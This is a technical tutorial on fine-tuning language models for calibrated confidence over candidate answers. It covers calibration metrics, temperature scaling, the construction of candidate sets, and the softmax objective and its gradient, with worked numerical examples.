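# Fine-tuning language models for calibrated confidence with softmax and margin objectives over candidate answers

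## Confidence, candidate answers and calibration

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. When the text is a question, the probability of an answer can serve as the model's confidence in it. That confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that answers with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Many models are poorly calibrated, and one way to improve them is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

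Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, put question-answering tasks to three language models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, and found their probabilities poorly calibrated. One of the examples is a school science question. It begins "Oxygen and sugar are the products of" and offers four options, of which photosynthesis is the right one. The probabilities that Jiang and colleagues report for T5, before and after fine-tuning for calibration, are these:

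| Candidate answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cell division | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| digestion | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| photosynthesis (correct) | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| respiration | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Before the extra training, the model gave a wrong answer a probability of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places. Afterwards, it gave the right answer 0.83 and the other three a combined 0.17. This example shows what the training changes, but a single question cannot show that a model is calibrated, because its answer is either right or wrong.

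### From tokens to a confidence

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a question X and an answer Y made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{|Y|} P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}),$$

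where y with the subscript "<i" stands for the tokens of the answer that come before the i-th. Suppose the answer is "cell division", that each word is one token, and that the model gives "cell" a probability of 0.3 and then gives "division", once "cell" is in place, a probability of 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. In practice people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The score of an answer, s(Y), is its log probability, here ln 0.3 + ln 0.9, or about −1.31.

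This raw probability is awkward as a measure of confidence, because the answer competes with every other string of text the model could produce, including rewordings of itself and plain nonsense. So Jiang and colleagues compare it only with a candidate set, the answers under consideration for that question. In a multiple-choice test these are the printed options. Dividing one candidate's probability by the total for all the candidates gives its normalised confidence:

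$$P_N(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} P(Y' \mid X)} = \frac{e^{s(Y)}}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} e^{s(Y')}},$$

where I(X) is the candidate set. If four options have raw probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, their total is 0.10 and their normalised confidences are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The figures in the photosynthesis table are normalised in this way.

The normalised figures don't show how much probability the model gave to text outside the candidate set, which was 90% in the four-option example. They also add up to 1 whether or not the right answer is among the candidates. A normalised confidence of 0.6 therefore means 0.6 on the assumption that one of the candidates is correct, which is guaranteed in a multiple-choice test but not for most questions outside one.

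### Calibration and overconfidence

The usual formal definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. According to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the model's confidence. In words: take all the answers with confidence p, and a share p of them is right. Out of 100 answers at 0.8, one expects 80 correct. No real model meets the condition exactly, and no finite test could confirm it for every value of p, so the practical question is how large the gap is.

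A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier, whose average confidence was close to its accuracy, with a newer 110-layer one. The newer network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In the language models that Jiang and colleagues tested, most confidences were near 0 or 1, much as in the photosynthesis question. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found most of them clearly overconfident.

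*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a looser definition, under which predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. If a calibrated model answers 100 questions and its confidences sum to 73, then 73 of the answers should be right. Calibration in this sense is useful for estimating how many answers are right, but it doesn't identify which ones.

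### Two ways to measure the gap

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here n is the number of answers, M the number of bins and |B_m| the number of answers in bin m. For example, 100 answers might fall into two bins. The lower bin holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.40, and 14 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.35 and the gap is 0.05. The upper bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 42 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14, of which 0.12 comes from overconfidence in the upper bin. Guo and colleagues used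 15 bins and counted only the answer the model chose, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted every candidate, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, averaged over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.81 and a right one receives 0.01.

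The score is older than the field. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasters at the United States Weather Bureau. He wanted a score that would give a forecaster no reason to state anything but his real opinion. The square does this. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, while a stated confidence of 1 costs 0.30, and every other figure also costs more than 0.21. The name for a loss with this property, lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one, is a proper scoring rule. (Brier summed over all possible outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event his figures are twice the modern ones.)

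### Calibrated and useless

A calibrated model is not necessarily a good one. If a model gives each option of every four-option question a confidence of 0.25, its ECE over all the options is zero, because exactly one option in four is right. But those confidences give the user no information beyond the number of options. A model that puts a confidence of 1 on the right answer every time also has an ECE of zero.

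The Brier score does separate the two models. If the first model picks an option at random, its picks have an average Brier score of about 0.19, while the second model's average is 0. Brier made the same comparison with rain forecasts. In his sample of ten forecasts it rained three times, so a forecaster who gave a 30% chance every time would have matched the observed frequency exactly but scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale. The real forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. He concluded that a good match between forecast and frequency does not show that forecasts are useful, and that the most useful ones are generally near 0 or 1, provided the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

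Calibration error can even favour forecasts that ignore the evidence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under the existing measures it examines, a forecaster who always states the base rate (the overall share of cases in which an event happens) gets an expected error no higher than one who states the true probabilities. This is largely because samples are finite. A constant forecast puts every case in one bin, where luck mostly averages out, while varied forecasts leave fewer cases in each bin, so chance can create larger gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has improved a model, and one also has to look at accuracy.

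Conversely, a model can be badly calibrated but still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues describe a hypothetical model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its confidence values don't match its accuracy, since its answers at 0.8 are never right. But anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every mistake, because that requires only that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

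### What a user gains

The most obvious benefit of calibration is a rule for when not to answer. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence exceeds 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be wrong, as Plaut and colleagues point out, and no labelled questions are needed to set the threshold. The threshold can also reflect the penalty for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores zero. At a calibrated confidence of p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The threshold is therefore 0.5 when a mistake loses one point and 0.67 when it loses two. Plaut and colleagues tried this scoring on their chat models. The models were not calibrated, so the researchers used 20 labelled questions to choose the threshold, and abstaining still improved the results substantially.

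When a model's confidence is low, a system can use another source of information instead of withholding an answer. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a diagnostic network that passes a low-confidence case to a human doctor, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence.

Höltgen proves that choosing the action with the highest expected benefit produces the highest total benefit if the predictions are calibrated within each group of cases with the same stakes. Calibration over the whole test set is not enough. A medical model could be overconfident about drug doses and underconfident about anatomy, and the two errors could cancel in the average. A doctor who relied on it for doses would still get overconfident answers.

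The best-calibrated probabilities may not be the best ones for teaching people. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous ones. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only its predicted labels. When the novices later worked alone, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, mainly because people gave fewer extreme judgements. This experiment tested what people retain after they stop using the model, whereas the case for calibrated confidence concerns decisions they make while using it.

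### Repairing confidence without retraining

Temperature scaling is the cheapest repair, and the standard against which any fine-tuning method has to justify its cost. It divides every candidate's score by one positive number T, the temperature, before computing the normalised confidence:

$$P_T(Y \mid X) = \frac{e^{s(Y)/T}}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} e^{s(Y')/T}}.$$

Applying a temperature T has the same effect as raising each normalised confidence to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. For example, if T = 2 and four candidates have confidences of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, their square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives new confidences of about 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. A temperature above 1 flattens the confidences, and one below 1 sharpens them.

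Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's choice or its accuracy, because dividing the scores by a positive number and then exponentiating them preserves their order. Conversely, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among all methods that recompute the scores as weighted sums of the old ones plus constants, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the model's choice.

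To find T, one takes questions with known answers that were not used in training and picks the value that minimises the average negative log of the probability assigned to the right answer. This takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to fit. Guo and colleagues report that fitting T cut the ECE of the 110-layer image classifier from 0.165 to 0.013. But the fit can go wrong on a small sample. Mattei and Loureiro note that if the model happens to get all of those questions right, the best T is zero, which would set every confidence to 1.

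The temperature setting in a chat program works differently because it rescales probabilities at each token, not over whole answers, and so can change how the answers rank. Suppose the model has two alternatives at each step, and one answer has token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 while another has 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives answer probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36. A token-by-token temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.35 and 0.30, so the first answer now ranks higher.

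### Two objectives for fine-tuning

Temperature scaling could have made T5 less certain of "respiration", but "respiration" would still have come first. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can change the scores differently for each question and put a different answer first, which may be better or worse. Ordinary training for question answering raises the probability of the correct text without explicitly comparing it with the wrong candidates. Jiang and colleagues proposed two objectives that make this comparison. The softmax objective raises the correct answer's share of the candidate set's total probability. The margin objective raises the correct answer's score relative to each wrong one's until the gap reaches a fixed margin, τ. Both objectives need wrong answers for comparison. If the correct answer is the only candidate, its normalised confidence is 1 from the start, both losses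 are zero, and the model learns nothing.

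## Collecting candidate answers and scoring them

The source of wrong answers depends on the kind of question. Multiple-choice questions already include them. If the answer is a phrase in a passage, other phrases from that passage can be used as wrong answers. For open questions, the model's own mistakes are a common source.

### Three sources of candidates

For multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues put the question and its options, marked (A), (B) and so on, into the model's input and computed the probability of each option's text. Collecting candidates leaves little room for error here because the test writers have already chosen a few distinct options.

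Passages take more work because a 200-word passage contains about 3,800 spans of up to 20 words, too many to score for every question. Jiang and colleagues therefore took the ten tokens in the passage that were most probable as the first token of the answer, scored the spans beginning with each one, and kept the best five spans as candidates. For a question about civil disobedience, the candidates included "head of government", "head of government of a country", "public official" and "public officials". These are two answers, each worded two ways. If training counts one wording as right and the other as wrong, the model has to learn to distinguish answers that mean almost the same thing. Calibration improved less on these span sets than on printed options, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that the candidates were part of the reason.

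They left out open questions because a reworded correct answer is still correct and they had no good way to grade it. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, had GPT-4 judge whether an answer meant the same as the dataset's reference answer. For training with a margin objective, they used the reference as the correct candidate and sampled answers from the model until they had three wrong ones per question. The model's own mistakes are useful for training because it is likely to make them, whereas it might never produce a wrong multiple-choice option on its own.

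*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that independent samples mostly repeat the most likely answers. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, twenty samples may contain only two or three different answers. One alternative is beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and so ends with different ones. Another is to ask the model for a list. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) prompts the model for three plausible wrong answers that are of the same type and level of detail as the right one, and clearly distinct from it and from each other. For the capital of France, its examples are Lyon, Marseille and Bordeaux.

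### Scoring the letter or the full text

Once the candidates are in place, there are several ways to score them. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare three formats:

| Format | What the model sees | What gets a score | Can option order matter? | Can answer length matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question only | The text of each answer | No | Yes |
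| Letter | The question and the lettered options | The letter | Yes | No |
| Hybrid | The question and the options, without letters | The text of each answer | Yes | Yes |

The method of Jiang and colleagues is close to the hybrid format, except that their options did have letters.

Letter scoring takes little compute, since one step of the model gives the probabilities of all the letters. But the model has to connect each answer with its letter, and small models are bad at this. Qian and colleagues compared the formats on 13 Finnish and Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters and on three multilingual models with 7 to 9 billion, to see which format tracked the progress of training most clearly. Cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons on the small models and 61% on the larger ones, while letter scoring won 20% and 38%. These results are about measuring what a model has learned, and the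 formats could rank differently for calibration.

With a chat model, one first has to find the answer letter in the reply. Plaut and colleagues searched each reply for the first option label, such as "A." or "B.", and used the probability of that token as the confidence. If a reply contained neither a letter nor the text of an option, they counted it as wrong and gave it a confidence of zero. They computed the probability over the whole vocabulary, so any probability on tokens outside the candidate set lowers the confidence.

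The most probable first token can also indicate a different option from the one the model names in its text. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment in which this sometimes happened, and in those cases the text answer was more stable than the first-token answer when the options changed order.

### Long and short answers

A score that adds up log probabilities falls with every extra token. Suppose one candidate is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another is four tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The longer answer has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so a softmax over the two scores gives the short answer 0.45 and the longer one 0.55. A fifth token at 0.7 would lower the longer answer's probability to about 0.17, below the short answer's 0.2.

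The usual correction is to divide the score by the number of tokens, |Y|:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(Y) = \frac{s(Y)}{|Y|}, \qquad e^{s_{\text{mean}}(Y)} = P(Y \mid X)^{1/|Y|}.$$

The second expression is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, it is 0.2 for the short answer and 0.7 for the long one, which gives shares of 0.22 and 0.78. Adding a fifth token with probability 0.7 to the long answer would not change these values. Liu and colleagues used the geometric mean as their confidence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method that estimates the model's uncertainty, computes its ECE from scores of this kind.

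Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length gives a score that is no longer the model's probability for the answer, as Qian and colleagues note, and this directly affects calibration. Suppose one four-token answer has a probability of 0.7 per token and another has 0.35. Their total probabilities are in the ratio 16 to 1, so normalising over the two gives the first a confidence of 0.94. Their geometric means are in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives it 0.67. When all the candidates have the same length, dividing by that length is temperature scaling with T equal to the length. Changing the scoring rule can therefore make an overconfident model look better calibrated even though the model itself has not changed.

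Dividing an answer's score by its length does not always remove the effect of length. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that, on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, scores correlated with answer length both before and after division by the number of bytes. Averages can even favour long answers, because the later tokens of a phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones.

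A different correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability without the question. An answer with probabilities of 0.02 after the question and 0.001 without it has a ratio of 20, while an answer with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02 has a ratio of 2. The correction ranks the first answer higher, although the second is more probable after the question, mainly because it is a common phrase. These ratios can exceed 1, so they are useful for ranking but are not probabilities.

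### The same answer in other words

The probability a model gives an answer also depends on how the answer is worded. In one question used by Jiang and colleagues, Addison practises for his driving test for months, and the correct description of him is "devoted". They report probabilities of 0.04 for "devoted", 0.94 for "dedicated", 0.11 for "commitment" and 0.39 for "dedication". These add up to more than 1, so they can't all be shares of a single total. A model can evidently identify the right answer and still give the listed wording a low score.

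Their remedy was to add up the probabilities of several wordings:

$$P(Y) = \sum_{Q \in \text{para}(Y)} P(Q \mid X),$$

where para(Y) is a set of paraphrases of the candidate Y. The sums then take the place of the single probabilities in the normalised confidence. Suppose the right answer has three wordings with a probability of 0.1 each, and the wrong answer has one wording with 0.2. Comparing one wording of each gives the right answer a confidence of 0.33, while adding up its wordings gives it 0.6.

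To obtain the paraphrases, Jiang and colleagues translated each candidate into German and back. They made ten translations each way, which produced up to 100 versions per candidate, many of them duplicates, and kept the five most frequent. They recommend using between five and ten, since more require extra computation but add little benefit. The paraphrases need to mean the same as the original, because a loose translation can add probability that belongs to a different answer.

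### Order and labels

When the model is given a list of options, its probabilities depend partly on each option's position and label. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through positions A to D and found that some models avoided D. The test couldn't show whether they avoided the letter or the last position, because D was always last. Preferences also differ between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned more toward the middle when there were five.

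The clearest evidence that position shifts probability comes from tests with identical options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. These are decision models, which take a text and a list of choices and return a probability for each choice instead of writing a reply. One list contained five copies of the same passage about Shirley Temple, so each copy should have received 0.20. Jev gave the first copy 0.43, d1 gave it 0.66 and Luna gave it 0.82. Across all lists of identical copies, the gap between the highest and lowest probability averaged 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

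The effect was much smaller when only one choice was correct. When Munot moved the correct tool from first to tenth place in a list, accuracy changed by at most 4 points for Jev and d1, but fell by 13 points for Luna. Position seems to matter most when the model has little else to separate the candidates, which is also when a calibrated confidence would be most useful.

Averages can hide the effect of option order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined questions on which the model could either answer or abstain. Using one fixed order instead of averaging over all rotations changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the order of the options changed.

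One way to reduce the effect of option order is to run each question once for every rotation of the list, so that each option occupies every position once, and average the log probabilities. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes an experiment on two tasks with 20 options each that combined this with a correction for the model's general preference for certain labels. The share of questions on which the answer changed with the order fell from 0.33 to 0.18 or less, but each question took 20 runs instead of one. Shuffling the options during training takes less computation but doesn't remove the effect entirely. A scoring layer trained this way still changed 2.3% to 2.8% of its answers when only the order changed.

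### When no candidate is right

Because normalised confidences always add up to 1, a wrong candidate can get high confidence when the right answer is missing from the candidates. For example, raw probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 normalise to 0.75 and 0.25, just as 0.6 and 0.2 do.

Munot gave the decision models lists with no correct choice. Jev and d1 answered all of them, while Luna declined almost half of the lists made up of random choices. On the lists they answered, the models' average confidence was between 0.49 and 0.87. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) similarly reports that, for six models that answer questions about videos, removing the right option hardly lowered their confidence in the one they chose.

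One fix is to add "none of the above" as a candidate, but in Munot's tests this option was less reliable when the wrong choices were more plausible. The models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists whose other choices were unrelated to the question, but only 7% to 37% of the time on human-rights cases in which none of the ten listed articles had been breached. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was the right answer, still well below the models' ordinary accuracy.

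*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) lists a model's own sampled answers, followed by "none of the above". The model must choose one of the sampled answers, and the probability of "none of the above" only lowers the confidence in that choice.

### When several candidates are right

Some questions have more than one acceptable answer, and it matters whether any one of them will do or the user needs them all. If any one will do, the training loss can add up their probabilities. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, use

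$$L = -\log \sum_{k \in A} p_k,$$

where A is the set of accepted answers and p_k the normalised confidence of answer k. (They add a version of the Brier score that merges the accepted answers in the same way.) If three candidates have confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first two are acceptable, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Counting only the first as correct would give 0.69 and push the second one down. How the 0.8 is divided makes no difference to the loss.

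That indifference is a problem when the user needs every correct answer. For example, determining whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older requires both players' dates of birth, which were in two of the ten passages that Munot supplied. All three decision models gave Rubin's passage more than 0.90 and Sharapova's less than 0.10. No confidence threshold fixes this reliably, because the correct answers have to share a total of 1. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate removes that constraint, but in eight of Munot's nine combinations of model and dataset, it identified the complete set of correct answers less often than the list did, even with the best threshold for each method.

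### A design in which order cannot matter

Cloze scoring avoids order effects by hiding the other options, which also prevents the model from comparing them. The Narrow Decision Model, from October 2026, compares the options without presenting them in any order. It is intended to route court communications to the right office. All of its authors work for Softplan, the company building it, so the results below come from its developer.

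The model reads the document, the question and the options as separate blocks of text. While it processes an option, it can use the words of that option, the question and the document, but a mask blocks every other option. The model also numbers tokens by position, and each option's numbering starts from the same point, as if it were the only option, so the model's summary of an option doesn't depend on its place in the list. A small additional network then compares and scores the summaries without information about their order, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Two identical options would therefore get identical probabilities, unlike the five copies in Munot's lists.

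Antunes and colleagues shuffled the options of 905 questions, and their model kept the same answer every time. No probability changed by more than about two millionths, which is rounding error. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small general-purpose model not trained for the task, changed its answer on 41% of the questions, and single probabilities moved by up to 0.48. Its accuracy was about 0.28 in both orders, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes. In a test of the final scoring layer, accuracy was 0.705 with the comparison step and 0.655 when the layer scored each option alone.

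The design does not solve the problem of correct answers missing from the candidates. "None of these" was an option on 627 questions and the correct choice on 146. The model gave it a probability above 0.5 on only a quarter of those 146, with false alarms on 2.5% of the other questions. A second score, which rates each option independently, detected 66% of the 146 but gave false alarms on 29% of the others.

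The order test confirms a property that follows from the architecture and would hold for any data. The evidence on accuracy and calibration is much weaker, because nearly all of the validation used public datasets and fictitious organisations. A temperature fitted on fictitious data reduced the model's ECE on other fictitious data from 0.188 to 0.033, but made the probabilities worse on public datasets. The one trial with real legal documents measured agreement with another AI classifier rather than with human judgement. The model agreed with that classifier on 91.2% of the documents, compared with 90.2% for a simple word-frequency baseline.

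### A checklist for a candidate set

- Remove duplicates, and make sure that no wrong candidate is a rewording of the right one.
- Match the wrong answers to the right one in type, length and level of detail. If the reference answers are always tidier than the model's mistakes, fine-tuning may teach the model to recognise the style.
- Score every candidate for a question in the same way. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) follows this rule and never compares a letter with a long answer.
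- Choose between total and per-token scores before fitting a temperature, and keep the same rule in training and testing.
- Use the same number of paraphrases for each candidate, so that none gains probability just from having more wordings.
- Shuffle the options in training, and count how many answers change with the order in testing. This is especially important if a model wrote the questions: *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested put the right answer under D too rarely.
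- Include questions with no right candidate, at roughly the rate expected in use.
- Where several answers are acceptable, decide whether the system needs one of them or all.
- Record the candidates' total raw probability along with the normalised confidence. A very low total can be a sign that the right answer, or the right wording, is missing.

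## The softmax objective

Once every candidate has a score, the softmax objective combines the scores into one number that training tries to reduce: the negative log of the correct answer's normalised confidence. For a question X with the correct answer Y, Jiang and colleagues write it as

$$L(X,Y) = -\log \frac{e^{s(Y)}}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} e^{s(Y')}}.$$

The loss is 0 when the correct answer has all the confidence, 0.69 when it has half, and 4.6 when it has a hundredth, and the loss has no upper limit. The model has to score every candidate, so training on a question with four options takes about four times as much answer scoring as training on the correct answer alone.

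Jiang and colleagues applied this loss to UnifiedQA, a version of T5 already trained on a range of question-answering datasets. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model for 3,000 more steps with a batch size of 16.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss determines which scores go up, which go down and by how much. Let s_k be the score of candidate k, p_k its normalised confidence, and t_k its target, which is 1 for the correct candidate and 0 for the others. If the correct candidate is number c, the loss is

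$$L = -s_c + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to the correct score and 0 with respect to the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to s_k is e^{s_k} divided by the whole sum, which is p_k. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - t_k.$$

So the gradient for each candidate is its normalised confidence, minus 1 if the candidate is correct. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. For example, suppose four candidates have scores of −4, −3, −2.5 and −0.5, and the third is correct. The loss is −ln 0.1085, or 2.22. The last two columns show what would happen if one could subtract the gradient from the scores directly:

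| Candidate | Score | Confidence | Gradient | New score | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −3.07 | 0.09 |
| 3 (correct) | −2.5 | 0.11 | −0.89 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.30 | 0.51 |

Nearly all of the change is in the probabilities of the correct answer and the most probable wrong answer. The two weak candidates hardly change because lowering them further would improve the objective little. A second step would bring the correct answer to 0.63. Real training changes the model's weights, which affect many scores at once, so the probabilities follow this pattern less closely.

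A candidate's score is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient applies equally to each token. If the correct answer shares words with another candidate, their gradients partly cancel on those words. Suppose "public official" is the correct answer with a confidence of 0.3, and "public officials" has 0.6. The shared word "public" gets a gradient of −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, while the two endings get −0.7 and 0.6. Most of the training signal then goes into distinguishing singular from plural, which is one more reason to remove reworded duplicates from the candidate set.

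### The difference from ordinary likelihood training

Ordinary likelihood training minimises −s(Y), the negative log probability of the correct text. The gradient of this loss is −1 for the correct score and 0 for every other score, whatever the confidences are. Raising the probability of the correct text lowers the probability of other texts, because probabilities sum to 1, but the loss does not depend on which ones fall. Suppose two models both give the correct answer a probability of 0.08. The first gives 0.61 to one wrong candidate, and the second spreads the rest over thousands of strings outside the candidate set. The likelihood loss is about 2.5 for both. The softmax loss is above 2 for the first model and close to 0 for the second, which already gives the correct answer a much higher probability than any other candidate.

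The two losses have a simple relation. Let M be the total probability of all the candidates. Then

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -s(Y) + \log M.$$

In the four-score example, M is 0.757, so the softmax loss is 2.50 − 0.28 = 2.22. If the candidates' probabilities sum to nearly 1, log M is close to zero and the two losses are almost equal.

This may have been the case for much of UnifiedQA's training. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a fine-tuned UnifiedQA model produced one of the listed options 99.4% of the time on a set of science questions. On questions like these, softmax training would be close to additional likelihood training on the same data. Jiang and colleagues compared their softmax-trained model with the original UnifiedQA rather than with UnifiedQA after 3,000 extra steps of ordinary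 training, so their comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra steps.

### Why the loss rewards accurate probabilities

The softmax loss is a proper scoring rule. To see why, take a large group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, each with two candidates, and suppose the first candidate is right 70% of the time. The model has to give that candidate the same confidence p on all of them. Its average loss is

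$$E(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p).$$

The derivative is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the minimum. The average loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99.

The same holds for any number of candidates. Let q_k be the share of questions on which candidate k is right. For every positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to p_k/q_k for every candidate with q_k above zero gives

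$$\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - \sum_k q_k \le 0.$$

Rearranging,

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k \ge -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

The left side is the average loss at confidences p, and the right side is the average loss at the true shares q. The average loss reaches its minimum only when p = q.

The gradient leads to the same result. Its average over the group is p_k − q_k for each candidate. Training on questions where the first candidate is right raises its score, and training on the others lowers it. The two effects balance when the confidence equals the true share.

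### Why a large model still becomes overconfident

The proof assumes that the model can't tell the questions apart. A large model can tell almost all of its training questions apart, and each has a single fixed label. In the training data, the first candidate is therefore either always right or always wrong on a particular question, so the confidence with the lowest loss is 1 or 0 rather than 0.7.

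With two candidates, the loss depends only on the gap d between the correct score and the wrong one:

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-d}).$$

The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers it. Once the correct answer has the highest score on every training question, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every question without changing any answer. Doubling the scores is the same as applying a temperature of 0.5.

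Overconfidence raises the loss on new questions. Suppose the model learns a gap of 5 between its two candidates' scores, which gives a confidence of 0.993, but is right on only 70% of new questions. Its average loss on them is 1.51. With the same answers and a gap of 0.85, its confidence would be 0.7 and its loss 0.61.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe this as a typical pattern in deep learning. When a model separates its training examples well, high confidence is calibrated on those examples, and the overconfidence appears only on new data. They also analyse a simple linear classifier in which one quantity determines how confident the predictions are and another determines how well the classifier separates the two classes. The classifier is calibrated when these quantities are equal, but training does not force them to be equal.

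### When to stop training

The usual precaution is early stopping. After each pass through the training data, called an epoch, one computes the loss on validation questions the model has not trained on, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. After that point, growing overconfidence outweighs any further learning.

Berta and colleagues argue that stopping at the lowest validation loss ends training at the wrong point. They split the loss into calibration error, which an ideal adjustment of the probabilities after training could remove, and refinement error, which would remain. Refinement error falls as the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In their experiments, the two errors reached their minimums at different times. The version with the lowest validation loss was therefore a compromise, because its refinement error could still have fallen while its calibration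 was getting worse.

Their solution is to fit a temperature on the validation set after every epoch and keep the model with the lowest loss after temperature scaling. Suppose the validation loss is 0.60 after the second epoch and 0.70 after the fifth, but a fitted temperature reduces these to 0.58 and 0.52. Ordinary early stopping would keep the model from the second epoch, while their rule would keep the one from the fifth, along with its temperature. As an alternative that doesn't require fitting a temperature each time, they suggest early stopping based on the Brier score, which reacts less to sudden changes in calibration.

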